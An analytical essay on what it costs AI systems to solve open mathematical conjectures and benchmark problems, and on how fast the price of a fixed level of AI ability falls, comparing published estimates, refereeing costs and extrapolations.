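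For a model that solved none of the 68, the same method gives a success rate of at most 5.3 per cent, and so a price of at least $5,700 per solution. That minimum is below the estimate for Astra, so we can't conclude from the scores alone that Sol costs more per solution. The repeated attempts are better evidence that Astra is ahead, because it reliably solves two problems that Sol failed to solve.

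The last line of the table includes further attempts by Astra, many with larger budgets. These added problem 548, a 1962 conjecture about when a graph must contain every tree of a given size, and problem 571, whose proof Bloom considers the hardest of the five. They also brought problem 1 into the count. Epoch AI puts the total at over $220,000 "across all attempts", compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Two of the five solutions come from the benchmark run, so the larger figure presumably includes it. If it doesn't, the cost per solution is about $48,000 instead of $44,000. The total covers only computing, and the paper doesn't make clear whether it includes attempts cut short by technical faults.

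Astra's fourteen successful runs on the five problems cost between $47 and $1,384 each, and about $4,570 in total, so about 98 per cent of the money went to failed attempts. Fifty-six of the unsolved conjectures had two to five completed attempts each, 172 in all, and none succeeded. The extra $200,000 or so bought three more solutions at about $67,000 each, more than six times the price in the benchmark run.

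### Why the price rises with each failure

Problem 74 was solved on every attempt, while most of the others were never solved. A failed attempt is therefore evidence that a problem is one of the hard ones, and it should raise the expected cost of solving that problem. If every problem had the same chance of being solved in one attempt, past failures would not matter, and the next attempt would be as good value for money as the first.

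A standard model makes this precise. Let p be the chance that one attempt solves a given problem, and suppose that p varies from problem to problem according to a Beta(α, β) distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1)

The average of p is then α/(α+β), and a small α means that most problems have a chance close to zero. A problem with chance p fails k times in a row with probability (1−p)^k. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the density by this probability to get the distribution of p among problems that have failed k times:

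p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β+k−1)

This is a Beta(α, β+k) distribution, with an average of α/(α+β+k). If an attempt costs c, the expected price of a solution from the next attempt is

c(α+β+k)/α

This example uses c = $300, α = 0.1 and α+β = 3.4, which give an average success rate of 2/68, as in the benchmark run, but are otherwise arbitrary. A problem that nobody has tried has an expected price of 300 × 3.4/0.1 = $10,200. Each failure adds $3,000, so after ten failures the expected price is 300 × 13.4/0.1 = $40,200.

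This price applies to buying one more attempt on each of many problems with the same record of failure. Working on a single problem until it is solved has a different expected cost, which is infinite in this model when α is 1 or less, because too many problems have a near-zero chance of being solved on any given attempt.

The real problems seem to differ from one another more than those in the illustration. With the illustration's values, a problem that has been solved once has a 25 per cent chance of being solved on the next attempt, whereas Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time. If we keep the same average success rate but lower α+β to 0.5, an untried problem still costs $10,200, but after ten failures it costs $214,200. The repeated attempts had different budgets and harness settings, so we can't tell from them which values are right.

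### What larger budgets have bought

The clearest measurements come from *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), which tested models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention. With a limit of $50 per attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of them (30 per cent), and its successful runs cost $10 on average. If the 345 failures all used their full $50, the cost per solved problem, including failures, was about $127. A longer attempt may still solve a problem that a shorter one did not.

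In a random subset of 100 conjectures, the best model solved 44 per cent when the limit was raised to $200 per problem. Adamczewski found that every tenfold increase in spending added about ten percentage points, with no clear levelling off. At that rate, additional solutions become much more expensive. If raising the limit on 100 problems from $20 to $200 each increases the share solved from 34 to 44 per cent, the 56 problems still unsolved use up another $180 each, so the ten new solutions cost at least $1,000 apiece. If the pattern continued up to a limit of $2,000, the next ten would cost at least $8,000 apiece.

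Spending on a more elaborate harness has had mixed results. In Adamczewski's test, neither a library of mathematics papers nor a harness that delegated work to subagents raised the score. ProofCouncil, a harness built by an academic team, did better in the second round of First Proof. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), it solved six of the nine problems analysed at about $350 per problem, while a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four at about $12 per problem. That is $525 per solved problem for the harness and $27 for the single query. The two additional solutions cost about $1,500 each. The team had not tried to make ProofCouncil cheap, so a leaner version might narrow the gap.

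Repeated runs of a model may eventually stop solving new problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 127 runs, 32 of GPT-5 and the rest of other models of the time, on 290 questions whose answers the organisation already knew. Together, the runs solved 57 per cent of the questions at least once, and Epoch AI expected that share to level off below 70 per cent with further runs. Those models are now old and the limit applies only to them, but the pattern fits the idea that there are many problems a given model has almost no chance of solving.

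How one divides a budget also matters. Lin, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery*, had small models search for equations that fit scientific data, with budgets of up to 128 proposals. Developing several proposals in parallel worked better than making all the proposals independently or improving a single one step by step, and the best number to develop in parallel generally rose with the budget. This method depends on a verifier that can rank a slightly better equation above a bad one. Lean only accepts or rejects a finished proof, so it gives much less guidance on which failed attempt at an open conjecture to develop further.

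### The October release with failures included

Leech and colleagues' guess of $100 to $1,000 per result in OpenAI's October release covers only the runs that succeeded. To include the failures, assume that:

- the model made one attempt at each of about 4,000 problems
- a failed attempt cost as much as an average successful one
- the 372 sets of papers that OpenAI published each contain one valid solution
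- none of the unpublished answers was a valid solution

The total is then 4,000 times $100 to $1,000, or $400,000 to $4 million. Dividing by 372 gives about $1,100 to $10,800 per solved problem, nearly eleven times the cost of a successful run.

Any of these assumptions could be wrong. OpenAI claims complete solutions to only about 234 of the problems, and counting only those gives a range of $1,700 to $17,100 per solution. Failed attempts may well have cost more than successful ones, as they did in FrontierMath Erdős, where they ran until the budget was gone. If they cost three times as much, each of the 372 solutions cost about $3,000 to $30,300. Repeated attempts at the same problem would raise the price further, and so would the proof about the zeros of the zeta function, which did not come from the standard procedure. But OpenAI published only the answers it considered significant. Some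 of the unpublished answers may be valid solutions to minor problems, and counting them would lower the price.

The range overlaps with the $10,000 from FrontierMath Erdős, but the two figures come from different lists, and most of OpenAI's papers did not have to pass a Lean check. By 29 October, 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI, many of them in OpenAI's release. Within two months, the $44,000 per solution that Epoch AI spent on Astra was therefore probably out of date as a guide to the best system, though that system was not for sale.

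### Solving the same problems again

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, tested whether models could rediscover recent solutions without seeing them. They gave seven models 40 problems that had been solved since the start of 2026 and ten that were still open. The models were Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1-sol, GPT-6-luna and four with publicly available weights. Each model had one attempt of up to three hours per problem and had to produce a proof in Lean.

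Without access to the literature or the internet, the models solved between none and seven of the 40 problems. Giving them a collection of sources from before the solutions appeared did not consistently help. Across these two conditions, 44 of the models' 53 solutions were for the same three problems, which humans had solved with short constructions. With access to the live internet, the best model solved 27 problems, but mostly by looking up the answer. In 167 of the 181 successes with live access across all models, the model had opened a page with a published solution or a link to one. Erdős problem 152 is typical, with no solutions in 28 attempts without the live internet and 11 in 14 attempts with it. No model solved a problem that had no published solution.

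These results look hard to reconcile with the laboratories' claims, because AI systems had produced the original solutions to 27 of the 40 problems, most of them at OpenAI. The discrepancy arises partly because Yao and colleagues did not test the same systems. OpenAI's largest batches of results came from models it had not yet released, and Astra was not among the seven tested.

When they were free to stop, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two GPT models also ended their attempts early, typically within about four minutes. When the harness showed them the time left and made them continue, GPT-6.1-sol's solutions rose from two to seven and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from none to four. A laboratory can make its agents keep working too.

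How the problems were selected widens the gap further. A laboratory can try thousands of problems and publish the ones its model solves, while Yao and colleagues asked other models to solve those same problems. Requiring proofs in Lean also excludes correct arguments that the model can't formalise.

The failure on the ten open problems is weak evidence, because at Astra's 3 per cent success rate in FrontierMath Erdős, the expected number of solutions is only 0.3. The live-internet results are more informative because they show how easily a search for an existing answer can be mistaken for a cheap solution, as one would expect from Tao's objection about contamination. Yao and colleagues limited time rather than money, so their test doesn't give a price to compare with the laboratories' figures.

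### The cost of refereeing

Experts have to read a proof when it is not in Lean. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) brought thirty referees to Harvard for two days to grade the 39 submissions from four AI systems. The referees' time came to about 60 working days in total, or a day and a half per submission. Tao estimates that computing in this round cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

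Referees usually work unpaid, but their time is still a cost. If we assume that a day of it is worth $600, refereeing costs about $900 per submission, 75 times as much as a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro. Wrong proofs have to be refereed too, so on the nine problems in the ProofCouncil analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro's four solutions would cost about $2,050 each with refereeing, compared with $27 without it. Even at $100 a day, refereeing would cost more than the search.

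AI proofs can be especially tiresome to referee. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the proofs tended to explain routine steps in great detail and hard ones only briefly, and that some cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Several solutions to one problem borrowed wording without citation, in places line by line, from an earlier paper by the mathematician who posed the problem.

A team can save the expense by grading its own system, but then the result depends on the team's criteria. The developers of a system called Ansatz checked its answers to the same ten problems against the published solutions and referee summaries. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports ten passes, but one was for a partial answer, leaving nine complete solutions.

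Proofs accumulate unchecked when nobody pays for refereeing. Tao says the Erdős problems website already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check. Some of the people who submitted them admit they aren't qualified to check them. Tao thinks a result should not be published unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. By that standard, the cost of a solution also includes the time someone needs to understand it, and none of the published figures include that time.

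### The cost of checking formal statements

According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), mathematicians are coming to trust Lean, rather than referees, to check proofs. This saves much of the work of reading proofs, but someone must still check that the formal statements match the original problems. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom had only 18 new translations to review. The other 50 statements came from a public collection, and where it offered several versions of a problem, he chose one. Epoch AI says errors may still remain and is looking for more experts to review the statements.

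This kind of care is harder to take with hundreds of conjectures. Adamczewski took the 492 statements in OEIS Open from an earlier project without reviewing them again. He expects that some don't match the original conjectures and that these are probably easier to solve, which would make solutions look cheaper than they are. When he ran Claude Opus 4.8's proofs through a different checking program, the model's score fell from 147 to 144. The new checker rejected solutions to five conjectures with defective formal statements and accepted solutions to two that the original checker couldn't process.

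Yao and colleagues had AI agents review each of their 200 statements twice, independently. After repairs, at least one review still raised minor reservations about 61 statements, but none had an error that needed fixing. If a model appears to prove one of the open problems, Yao and colleagues set the problem aside and recheck its statement, because they consider a mistake in the statement more likely than new mathematics.

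Some questions have no single correct translation into a precise statement. Erdős problem 741 concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, which mathematicians define in several ways. An AI agent from Google DeepMind disproved the first part of the problem under one definition and proved it under another. That part remains open under a third. Bloom's website lists the problem as solved, and any price per solution that counts it relies on that decision.

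## How fast does the price of a fixed level of ability fall?

The fixed-performance price is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score on a given set of tasks. Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper at a fixed level of ability range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year. They differ mainly in what they hold constant and what they count as the price.

### How to build a price series

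One first picks a test and a score, say 75 per cent. At each date one looks for the cheapest model that reaches this score and notes what it costs to run the whole test. Suppose this is $60 in January 2025, $20 in July and $5 in January 2026. A model that scores 70 per cent for $1 doesn't count, and neither does one that scores 90 per cent for $200, because a cheaper model already reaches 75. Prices that fall by a constant factor form a straight line when one plots their logarithms against time:

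log(cost) = a − g × years

The best-fitting line through these three points falls by log 12 in a year. The price therefore falls twelvefold a year, and halves a little more often than every three and a half months. With only two points, the calculation is simpler:

yearly fall = (old cost ÷ new cost)^(12 ÷ months between them)

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models on the FrontierMath questions whose answers are already known. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27 per cent of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The newer model's price per token was higher, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

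A much steeper example comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They estimate that OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, for 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent, which they calculate as a 725-fold fall. That is about eightyfold a year. (They date o3 to 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini. The full o3 came out in April, and if it is the model they mean, the fall was faster still.)

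Both examples follow the definition, but one gives a rate about sixteen times the other, so a single pair of models is poor evidence of a trend.

### Five to ten times a year

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, used many more models. They worked out what it cost to run three tests between April 2024 and November 2025: GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics problems), and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix faults in real software. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used, as recorded by Epoch AI, by the lowest prices they could find on archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks the AI market. This gave 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

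They then dropped every model that cost more than an earlier one and scored worse, since a careful buyer would not choose it. To the remaining models they fitted the equation

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score y is the logarithm of y/(1 − y). It stretches the scale near 100 per cent, so going from 90 to 95 per cent counts for almost twice as much as going from 50 to 60. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost between models with the same score. This method uses models at every level, unlike a series with one threshold.

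The cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 5.3-fold a year (90 per cent confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5). The cost on the competition problems fell 11.7-fold a year (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 4.7-fold, but it rests on 13 data points and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the software data are also consistent with flat or rising prices.

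Across all models, including those a careful buyer would avoid, prices fell more slowly, by 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold. The decline also varied with ability, at 31-fold a year within the highest band of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold within the lowest.

Roodman and Bye find a similar pattern. The price of reaching a given score falls at first by 66 per cent a quarter, or 75-fold a year, but two years later by only 32 per cent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that a company can charge a premium while few others offer the same ability, and that competition and better technology then bring the price down. A rate measured in the first months after a breakthrough will be too high for later years.

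### Why the best models still cost more each year

Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available on each test rose by 3 to 18 times a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. This is compatible with falling prices because the best model of one year does more than the best model of the year before, and often uses far more tokens to do it. In this invented example, the price of any given score falls tenfold a year, but each new record takes a hundred times as much computation as the last:

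| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1's record score | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Year 2's record score | not possible | $100 | $10 |
| Year 3's record score | not possible | not possible | $1,000 |

The price of matching the first year's record falls by a factor of ten each year, while the price of matching the current record rises by the same factor.

ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, is an extreme case. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on it in the model's most expensive setting. A high score at that price is a poor guide to what a buyer with an ordinary budget could get.

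Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from higher spending. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 logit units a year among the best-value models, but Gundlach and colleagues find a rise of only 0.68 when they compare models of equal cost. Higher spending mattered less for the competition problems, where the annual rise drops from 2.6 to 2.2, and for SWE-bench Verified, where it drops from 1.10 to 0.89. The researchers think reinforcement learning may explain the difference. In this training, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust it towards the attempts that succeed, which can raise scores without making each answer more expensive.

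By late 2026 the gap between the best model and the others was still wide. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested models on long tasks at a computer's command line, at an average cost of about $48 per task. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 cost $3.71 per task. GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks and was by far the most expensive, averaging $101 per task it solved and $664 per task it didn't. For every model, at least 83 per cent of the cost went on tasks it never solved.

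### Why the estimates disagree

The most recent large estimate comes from David Roodman of Epoch AI. His *The plunging price of thought* (2026) finds that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. The fall is faster in mathematics (16 to 19-fold) than in games (7 to 10-fold). Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the figures for the years before 2023 are extrapolations. It gives the GPQA threshold as 81.25 per cent, the score expected from a model that can answer 75 per cent of the questions and guesses the rest from four options.

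Epoch AI's earlier work found much faster declines because it measured the price per token. At equal performance, that price fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with yearly rates from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the task and the score. This measure leaves out how many tokens a model needs. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so an answer can cost more even when the price per token falls. Epoch AI now says that its earlier estimate is not ideal evidence and was probably more exposed than most to contamination.

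On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning programming tasks, the cost of a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, which is a fall of about 65-fold a year. Different ways of fitting the trend give halving times from 1.7 to 2.4 months, or annual falls from 146-fold to 33-fold. The annual range is so wide because small differences in halving time compound over a year.

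OpenAI has claimed that the "price per intelligence unit" falls 40-fold a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice*. The claim comes without a definition of the unit or a list of the models and tasks behind it, so nobody can reproduce it. The figure is within the range of the other estimates but adds no independent evidence to them.

The lowest estimate comes from a different kind of calculation. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, wanted a price index of the kind that statistical offices publish, covering the whole market and not only its cheapest corner. Offices usually follow the price of the same product from month to month. In AI that method misses nearly everything, because developers seldom change the price of an existing model. They bring out a better one at a similar price. Zhu therefore estimated a single capability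 score for each model from thousands of benchmark results, and fitted the equation

log(price per token) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

The monthly term δ measures how prices change between models of equal capability. From January 2025 to July 2026 it fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms, or about 40 per cent. The average list price rose slightly, by 0.07 on the same scale, but models also became more capable, and adjusting for that subtracts 0.58, which gives the fall of 0.51.

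| Estimate | What it holds constant | What it counts as the price | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on one of three tests | All tokens used on the test | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10-fold |
| Roodman | Score on one of five tests | Cheapest way to reach the score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Epoch AI, earlier work | Score on a test | One token | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900-fold |
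| WeirdML | Score on 19 programming tasks | All tokens used per task | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | About 65-fold |
| OpenAI | An "intelligence unit" | Not stated | Not stated | 40-fold |
| Zhu | Capability estimated from many tests | One token, averaged over the models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Zhu's estimate of a 1.7-fold annual fall is far below Roodman's thirteenfold, and only part of the gap arises because Zhu used an average price and Roodman a minimum. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest of the more capable models, the price per token still fell just 1.6 to 2.3-fold a year. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the number of tokens used. In the FrontierMath example, the entire saving came from a model that needed fewer tokens, and an index of token prices doesn't include such savings. Roodman's series also starts two years earlier, when prices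 may have been falling faster.

Contamination, where a model has been trained on the test questions, is a problem for all of these estimates. A small, cheap model that is contaminated reaches the required score earlier than its ability would allow, so the price of that score appears to drop. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models in Zhu's scale show signs of contamination. Leaving them out hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it lowers the yearly fall from 0.51 to 0.34, or from 0.89 to 0.38 under another treatment of measurement error. Studies that rely on one public test at a time cannot average out the effect of contamination.

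### Has the price of a completed task stopped falling?

In August 2026, the first version of Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* claimed in its abstract that reasoning models had raised the number of tokens per task faster than the price of a token had fallen, so buyers no longer paid less for a finished task. It also gave a faster fall in the price per token, of 0.73 a year in logarithms.

Zhu withdrew the first claim in the November revision. Artificial Analysis had counted tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had applied those counts to all earlier months. The confidence intervals for the change in cost per task all include zero, so the data don't show whether the cost fell or rose. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so they can't be used to test Epoch AI's result.

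The 0.73 depends on a single month, August 2026. The revised paper gets the same number when it includes that month, but the August prices came from a different source, and nearly all the listings changed with it. Zhu now ends the index in July. The revised index does not fall from January to July 2026, although the uncertainty is large enough that prices could have fallen or risen moderately.

What companies pay also depends on discounts and which models they use. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. In September, Fortune published figures from the payments company Ramp showing that American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens, down 41 per cent from a peak of $1.15 in March. But the strongest models' share of their use fell from 53 to 45 per cent in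 about a month, so some of the saving came from buying weaker models. None of these figures hold ability constant.

### The same questions, older and newer models

A more direct test is to put the same questions to successive generations of models and compare the cost of each right answer. *Razavi-Bench* (2026) does this for analog circuits, which process continuous signals such as sound. Among questions that models answered with full credit both before 2026 and since July 2026, the median cost of a full-credit answer fell by only a quarter, from 5.2 to 3.9 cents, because cheaper models now get the answers right. Within each question, though, a full-credit answer became more expensive, because answers grew longer faster than tokens became cheaper.

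The cost of reaching a given overall score nevertheless fell sharply. The two results are compatible because this cost depends only on the cheapest model that reaches the score, while the cost of a typical right answer depends on all the models that give one. A new budget model that reaches the score can therefore sharply cut the cost of reaching it, while the cost of a typical right answer hardly changes as long as the other new models keep writing longer answers.

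*Razavi-Bench* also shows how quickly costs rise near the top. A score of about 88 per cent costs under $3 for 150 answers and 95 per cent costs about $8, but the last 3.5 points cost another $20. Each of those last points costs about eight times as much as a point between 88 and 95. The most accurate model, Gemini 4 Carbon, is more expensive per answer than its sibling Argon because it writes about 3.5 times as many tokens at the same price per token. Nearly two-thirds of the questions now cost about a cent each to answer reliably, so the hardest third accounts for most of the cost of the test.

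### Toby Ord's objection

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the cost of using AI will be a lasting burden. As Epoch AI summarises his argument, reinforcement learning mostly helps models make good use of longer outputs, so benefiting from it means paying for those outputs every time. By contrast, a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve ability. He compares two graphs of competition mathematics scores that OpenAI published with its model o1. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning (100 times 100).

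In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that new and harder tasks will often be expensive at first, since many require more steps, but disputes that they will stay expensive. Ord compared the cost of running models on tasks collected by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Every model he included was among the best when it came out, so his comparison can't show how cheaply a later, smaller model does the same task. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

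The 10,000-fold figure is weaker than the rest of Ord's case. OpenAI's graphs have only a few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. Better training methods can also make the curve for reinforcement learning steeper. Ord checked his estimate against later models and found similar results, but those results also came from one company.

Ord and Epoch AI are mostly describing different buyers. Ord is right about those who want the newest ability as soon as it exists, and the yearly rises that Gundlach and colleagues found support him. People who want the first solution to an open problem are usually in this group. Epoch AI is right about buyers who can wait, though its tenfold example is at the optimistic end of its own estimate of 5 to 10-fold a year. At fivefold a year, the $50,000 job would still cost $2,000 after two years.

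### AI costs and human wages

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, responded to Ord that a high price may still be a good one if a person would charge more. The result of that comparison depends heavily on the length of the task, because a long task offers more chances to fail.

METR measures ability by a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Suppose that the chance of success halves with every additional horizon H, so that a task of length L succeeds with probability 2^(−L/H). If an attempt costs c dollars per hour of human work it replaces, and a person earns w dollars an hour, the expected cost of a success divided by the human cost is

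(c ÷ w) × 2^(L/H)

With invented values of $5 for c, $100 for w and four hours for H, the AI costs a tenth as much as a person on a four-hour task, 80 per cent as much on a 16-hour task and almost 13 times as much on a 32-hour task. The costs are equal at about 17 hours.

If the price of an attempt falls tenfold, the break-even point moves from 17 to about 31 hours. Doubling the time horizon at the old price moves it to about 35 hours. In this calculation, a large price cut is therefore worth less than an AI that fails less often. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that recognising a success costs nothing. The repeated failures in FrontierMath Erdős suggest that the first assumption is too favourable to the AI on hard problems, and the cost of refereeing suggests that the second is too favourable as well.

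### What drives the fall, and what could stop it

Gundlach and colleagues split the decline into hardware, algorithms and competition. They take from earlier work that the hardware needed for a given amount of computing gets 30 per cent cheaper each year, which is a factor of about 1.4. To separate out competition, they look at open-weight models, which any company can download and run. Nobody can charge much more for these than the computing costs, so a fall in their price should reflect better technology. Dividing that fall by the hardware factor leaves the contribution of algorithms. Whatever open-weight models do not account for goes to competition. Their estimates multiply out as follows:

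| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition (the remainder) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The threefold contribution of algorithms looks consistent across the two tests, but it depends on leaving out models that were poor value. With all open-weight models included, the total fall in price on GPQA Diamond is only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval includes a price rise. The remainder is also an uncertain measure of competition, because developers of closed models may know technical tricks that open-weight developers don't, and the effect of those tricks would be counted in the same row.

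Competition is the easiest of the three to imagine ending, because a seller can give up its profit margin only once. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, the economist Nils Lehr suggests that some prices may already be below cost because investors are covering the companies' losses. If those investors wanted their money back, prices could rise without any change in the technology.

"Algorithms" here covers everything technical apart from hardware, including smaller models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the written reasoning of a large one, so that it gives similar answers at a much lower cost. Other improvements let the same model produce tokens with less computation, or reach an answer in fewer tokens. Epoch AI expects distillation to have limits, because a model below some size is probably too small to be a good general agent, however it is trained. Heavily distilled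 models also tend to be more brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so part of the measured fall in price may not carry over to other work. Developers can only distil an ability that a larger model already has, so these savings come after the expensive first version.

Hardware has improved steadily for longest, but on both tests it contributes much less than algorithms to the fall in price. At the hardware rate of 30 per cent a year, a tenfold fall would take about six and a half years, compared with less than a year and a half at the full rate for GPQA Diamond.

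## Can the fall be extrapolated to the next generations of models?

If prices keep falling five- to tenfold a year, a solution that costs $10,000 today will cost between $10 and $80 in three years. That estimate applies only to equally hard problems, and the problems that remain open tend to be harder. A forecast therefore has to account for both how quickly a given problem gets cheaper to solve and how much more a harder one costs.

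### The extrapolation and three cases

Let C be the price of a solution today. Suppose that each model generation divides the price of any given problem by G, and that each step up in difficulty multiplies it by H. After n generations, a problem d steps harder than today's costs

C × H^d ÷ G^n

If people move up s steps with every generation, d equals s × n, and the next problem they solve costs

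C × (H^s ÷ G)^n

This price falls when H^s is less than G, stays the same when they are equal, and rises when H^s is greater. The table starts from $10,000, roughly the price per solution in FrontierMath Erdős, and assumes that G is 5 and that people move up one step per generation.

| | Today | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An equally hard problem | $10,000 | $2,000 | $400 | $80 |
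| Next problem, if a step doubles the price (H = 2) | $10,000 | $4,000 | $1,600 | $640 |
| Next problem, if H = 5 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Next problem, if H = 20 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 | $640,000 |

After three generations, the highest price for the next problem is a thousand times the lowest, although the models improve equally fast in every row.

A G of 5 fits the lower yearly estimates from test scores if a generation lasts a year. If a generation lasts only six months, the same yearly fall gives a G of about 2.2, and the next problem still costs about $7,200 after three generations when H is 2. If only hardware kept improving, at its yearly factor of 1.4, the price in that row would rise.

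Buyers partly choose how many steps they move up per generation. With H at 20 and G at 5, a buyer who never spends more than $10,000 on a solution can still move up about half a step per generation (log 5 ÷ log 20 = 0.54). So a rising price may only mean that buyers are attempting harder problems faster than computing gets cheaper. OpenAI did this with the Navier–Stokes equations. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) puts the cost at no less than $10 million.

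### Do open problems get cheaper as fast as test scores?

The yearly rates come from questions with known answers, and there is little evidence that G is the same for open problems. Adamczewski's test on conjectures about integer sequences allows a rough estimate. With a limit of $200 per conjecture, the two newest models solved 43 to 44 per cent, only a few percentage points more than the generation before. Since ten times the spending adds about ten points, we can convert a lead in points into a price factor:

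G = 10^(lead ÷ 10)

A lead of three points gives a G of 2, and a lead of five points gives 3.2. But each score has a standard error of about five points, because this part of the test used only 100 conjectures. So the data are also compatible with no fall in price.

AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system built on a model from February 2026, had earlier solved 44 of the full 492 conjectures. Its developers told Adamczewski that each solution cost roughly $10. Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May, solved 147 at about the same average cost. Solutions more than tripled while the cost of each stayed level, as in the row with H = 5. However, the two systems used very different harnesses, and the $50 limit on Claude's attempts kept the average cost of its successful runs low regardless of how hard the problems were.

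Costs also vary a lot between runs of one model. GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problem 74 six times, and Adamczewski and Bloom report costs from $47 to $271. The budgets and settings differed somewhat, but the nearly sixfold spread is as large as a year's fall at the lower rates. Comparing a single run from each of two generations could easily suggest that costs had risen when they had not.

PutnamBench, a fixed list of 672 university competition problems stated in Lean, offers a longer record. The problems have known solutions, but a system has to produce a proof that a computer accepts. *Beyond the Library* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model from 2025, cost $18.30 per problem attempted and solved 47. If it attempted all 672, it cost about $260 per solved problem. About a year and a half later, *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that a system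 solved the whole list at $17.86 per problem. Compared with $260, that is about a fifteenfold fall, or about sixfold a year, which agrees with the estimates from test scores.

Comparing a different pair of systems would give a very different rate of decline. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* lists published costs from about 44 cents to $244 per problem and warns that developers calculate them differently. Some divide the total cost by all the problems, others by only those they solved. The developers of one system, Aleph, left out attempts made before they corrected faulty formal statements. *Beyond the Library* puts the cost of the main language model in another system, Hilbert, at about $39 per problem, while the $244 is someone else's estimate for Hilbert.

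### How much more does a harder problem cost?

PutnamBench also gives some idea of H. In the run that cost $17.86 per problem, the last two problems accounted for about $5,800 of the $12,000 total, or $2,900 each, while the rest averaged $9. Another developer, NearAI, published a run that solved every problem. According to *LEVER* (2026), the 50 most expensive problems in that run took a median of 9.6 hours each, the next 100 took 1.5 hours, and the remainder took 0.3 hours. If each group is one step in difficulty and time stands in for cost, H is 5 for the step from the remainder to the middle group and 6.4 for the step from there to the top 50. Dividing the top group further would give a much larger jump, since one problem took five and a half days.

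These estimates are circular, because *LEVER* ranks the problems by what it cost to solve them. To forecast the price of an unsolved problem, we need to know its difficulty beforehand. The best guides are human judgements, such as the prizes Erdős offered for some of his problems. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to existing methods. Such a problem would cost little to solve, even though its reputation suggests a high d.

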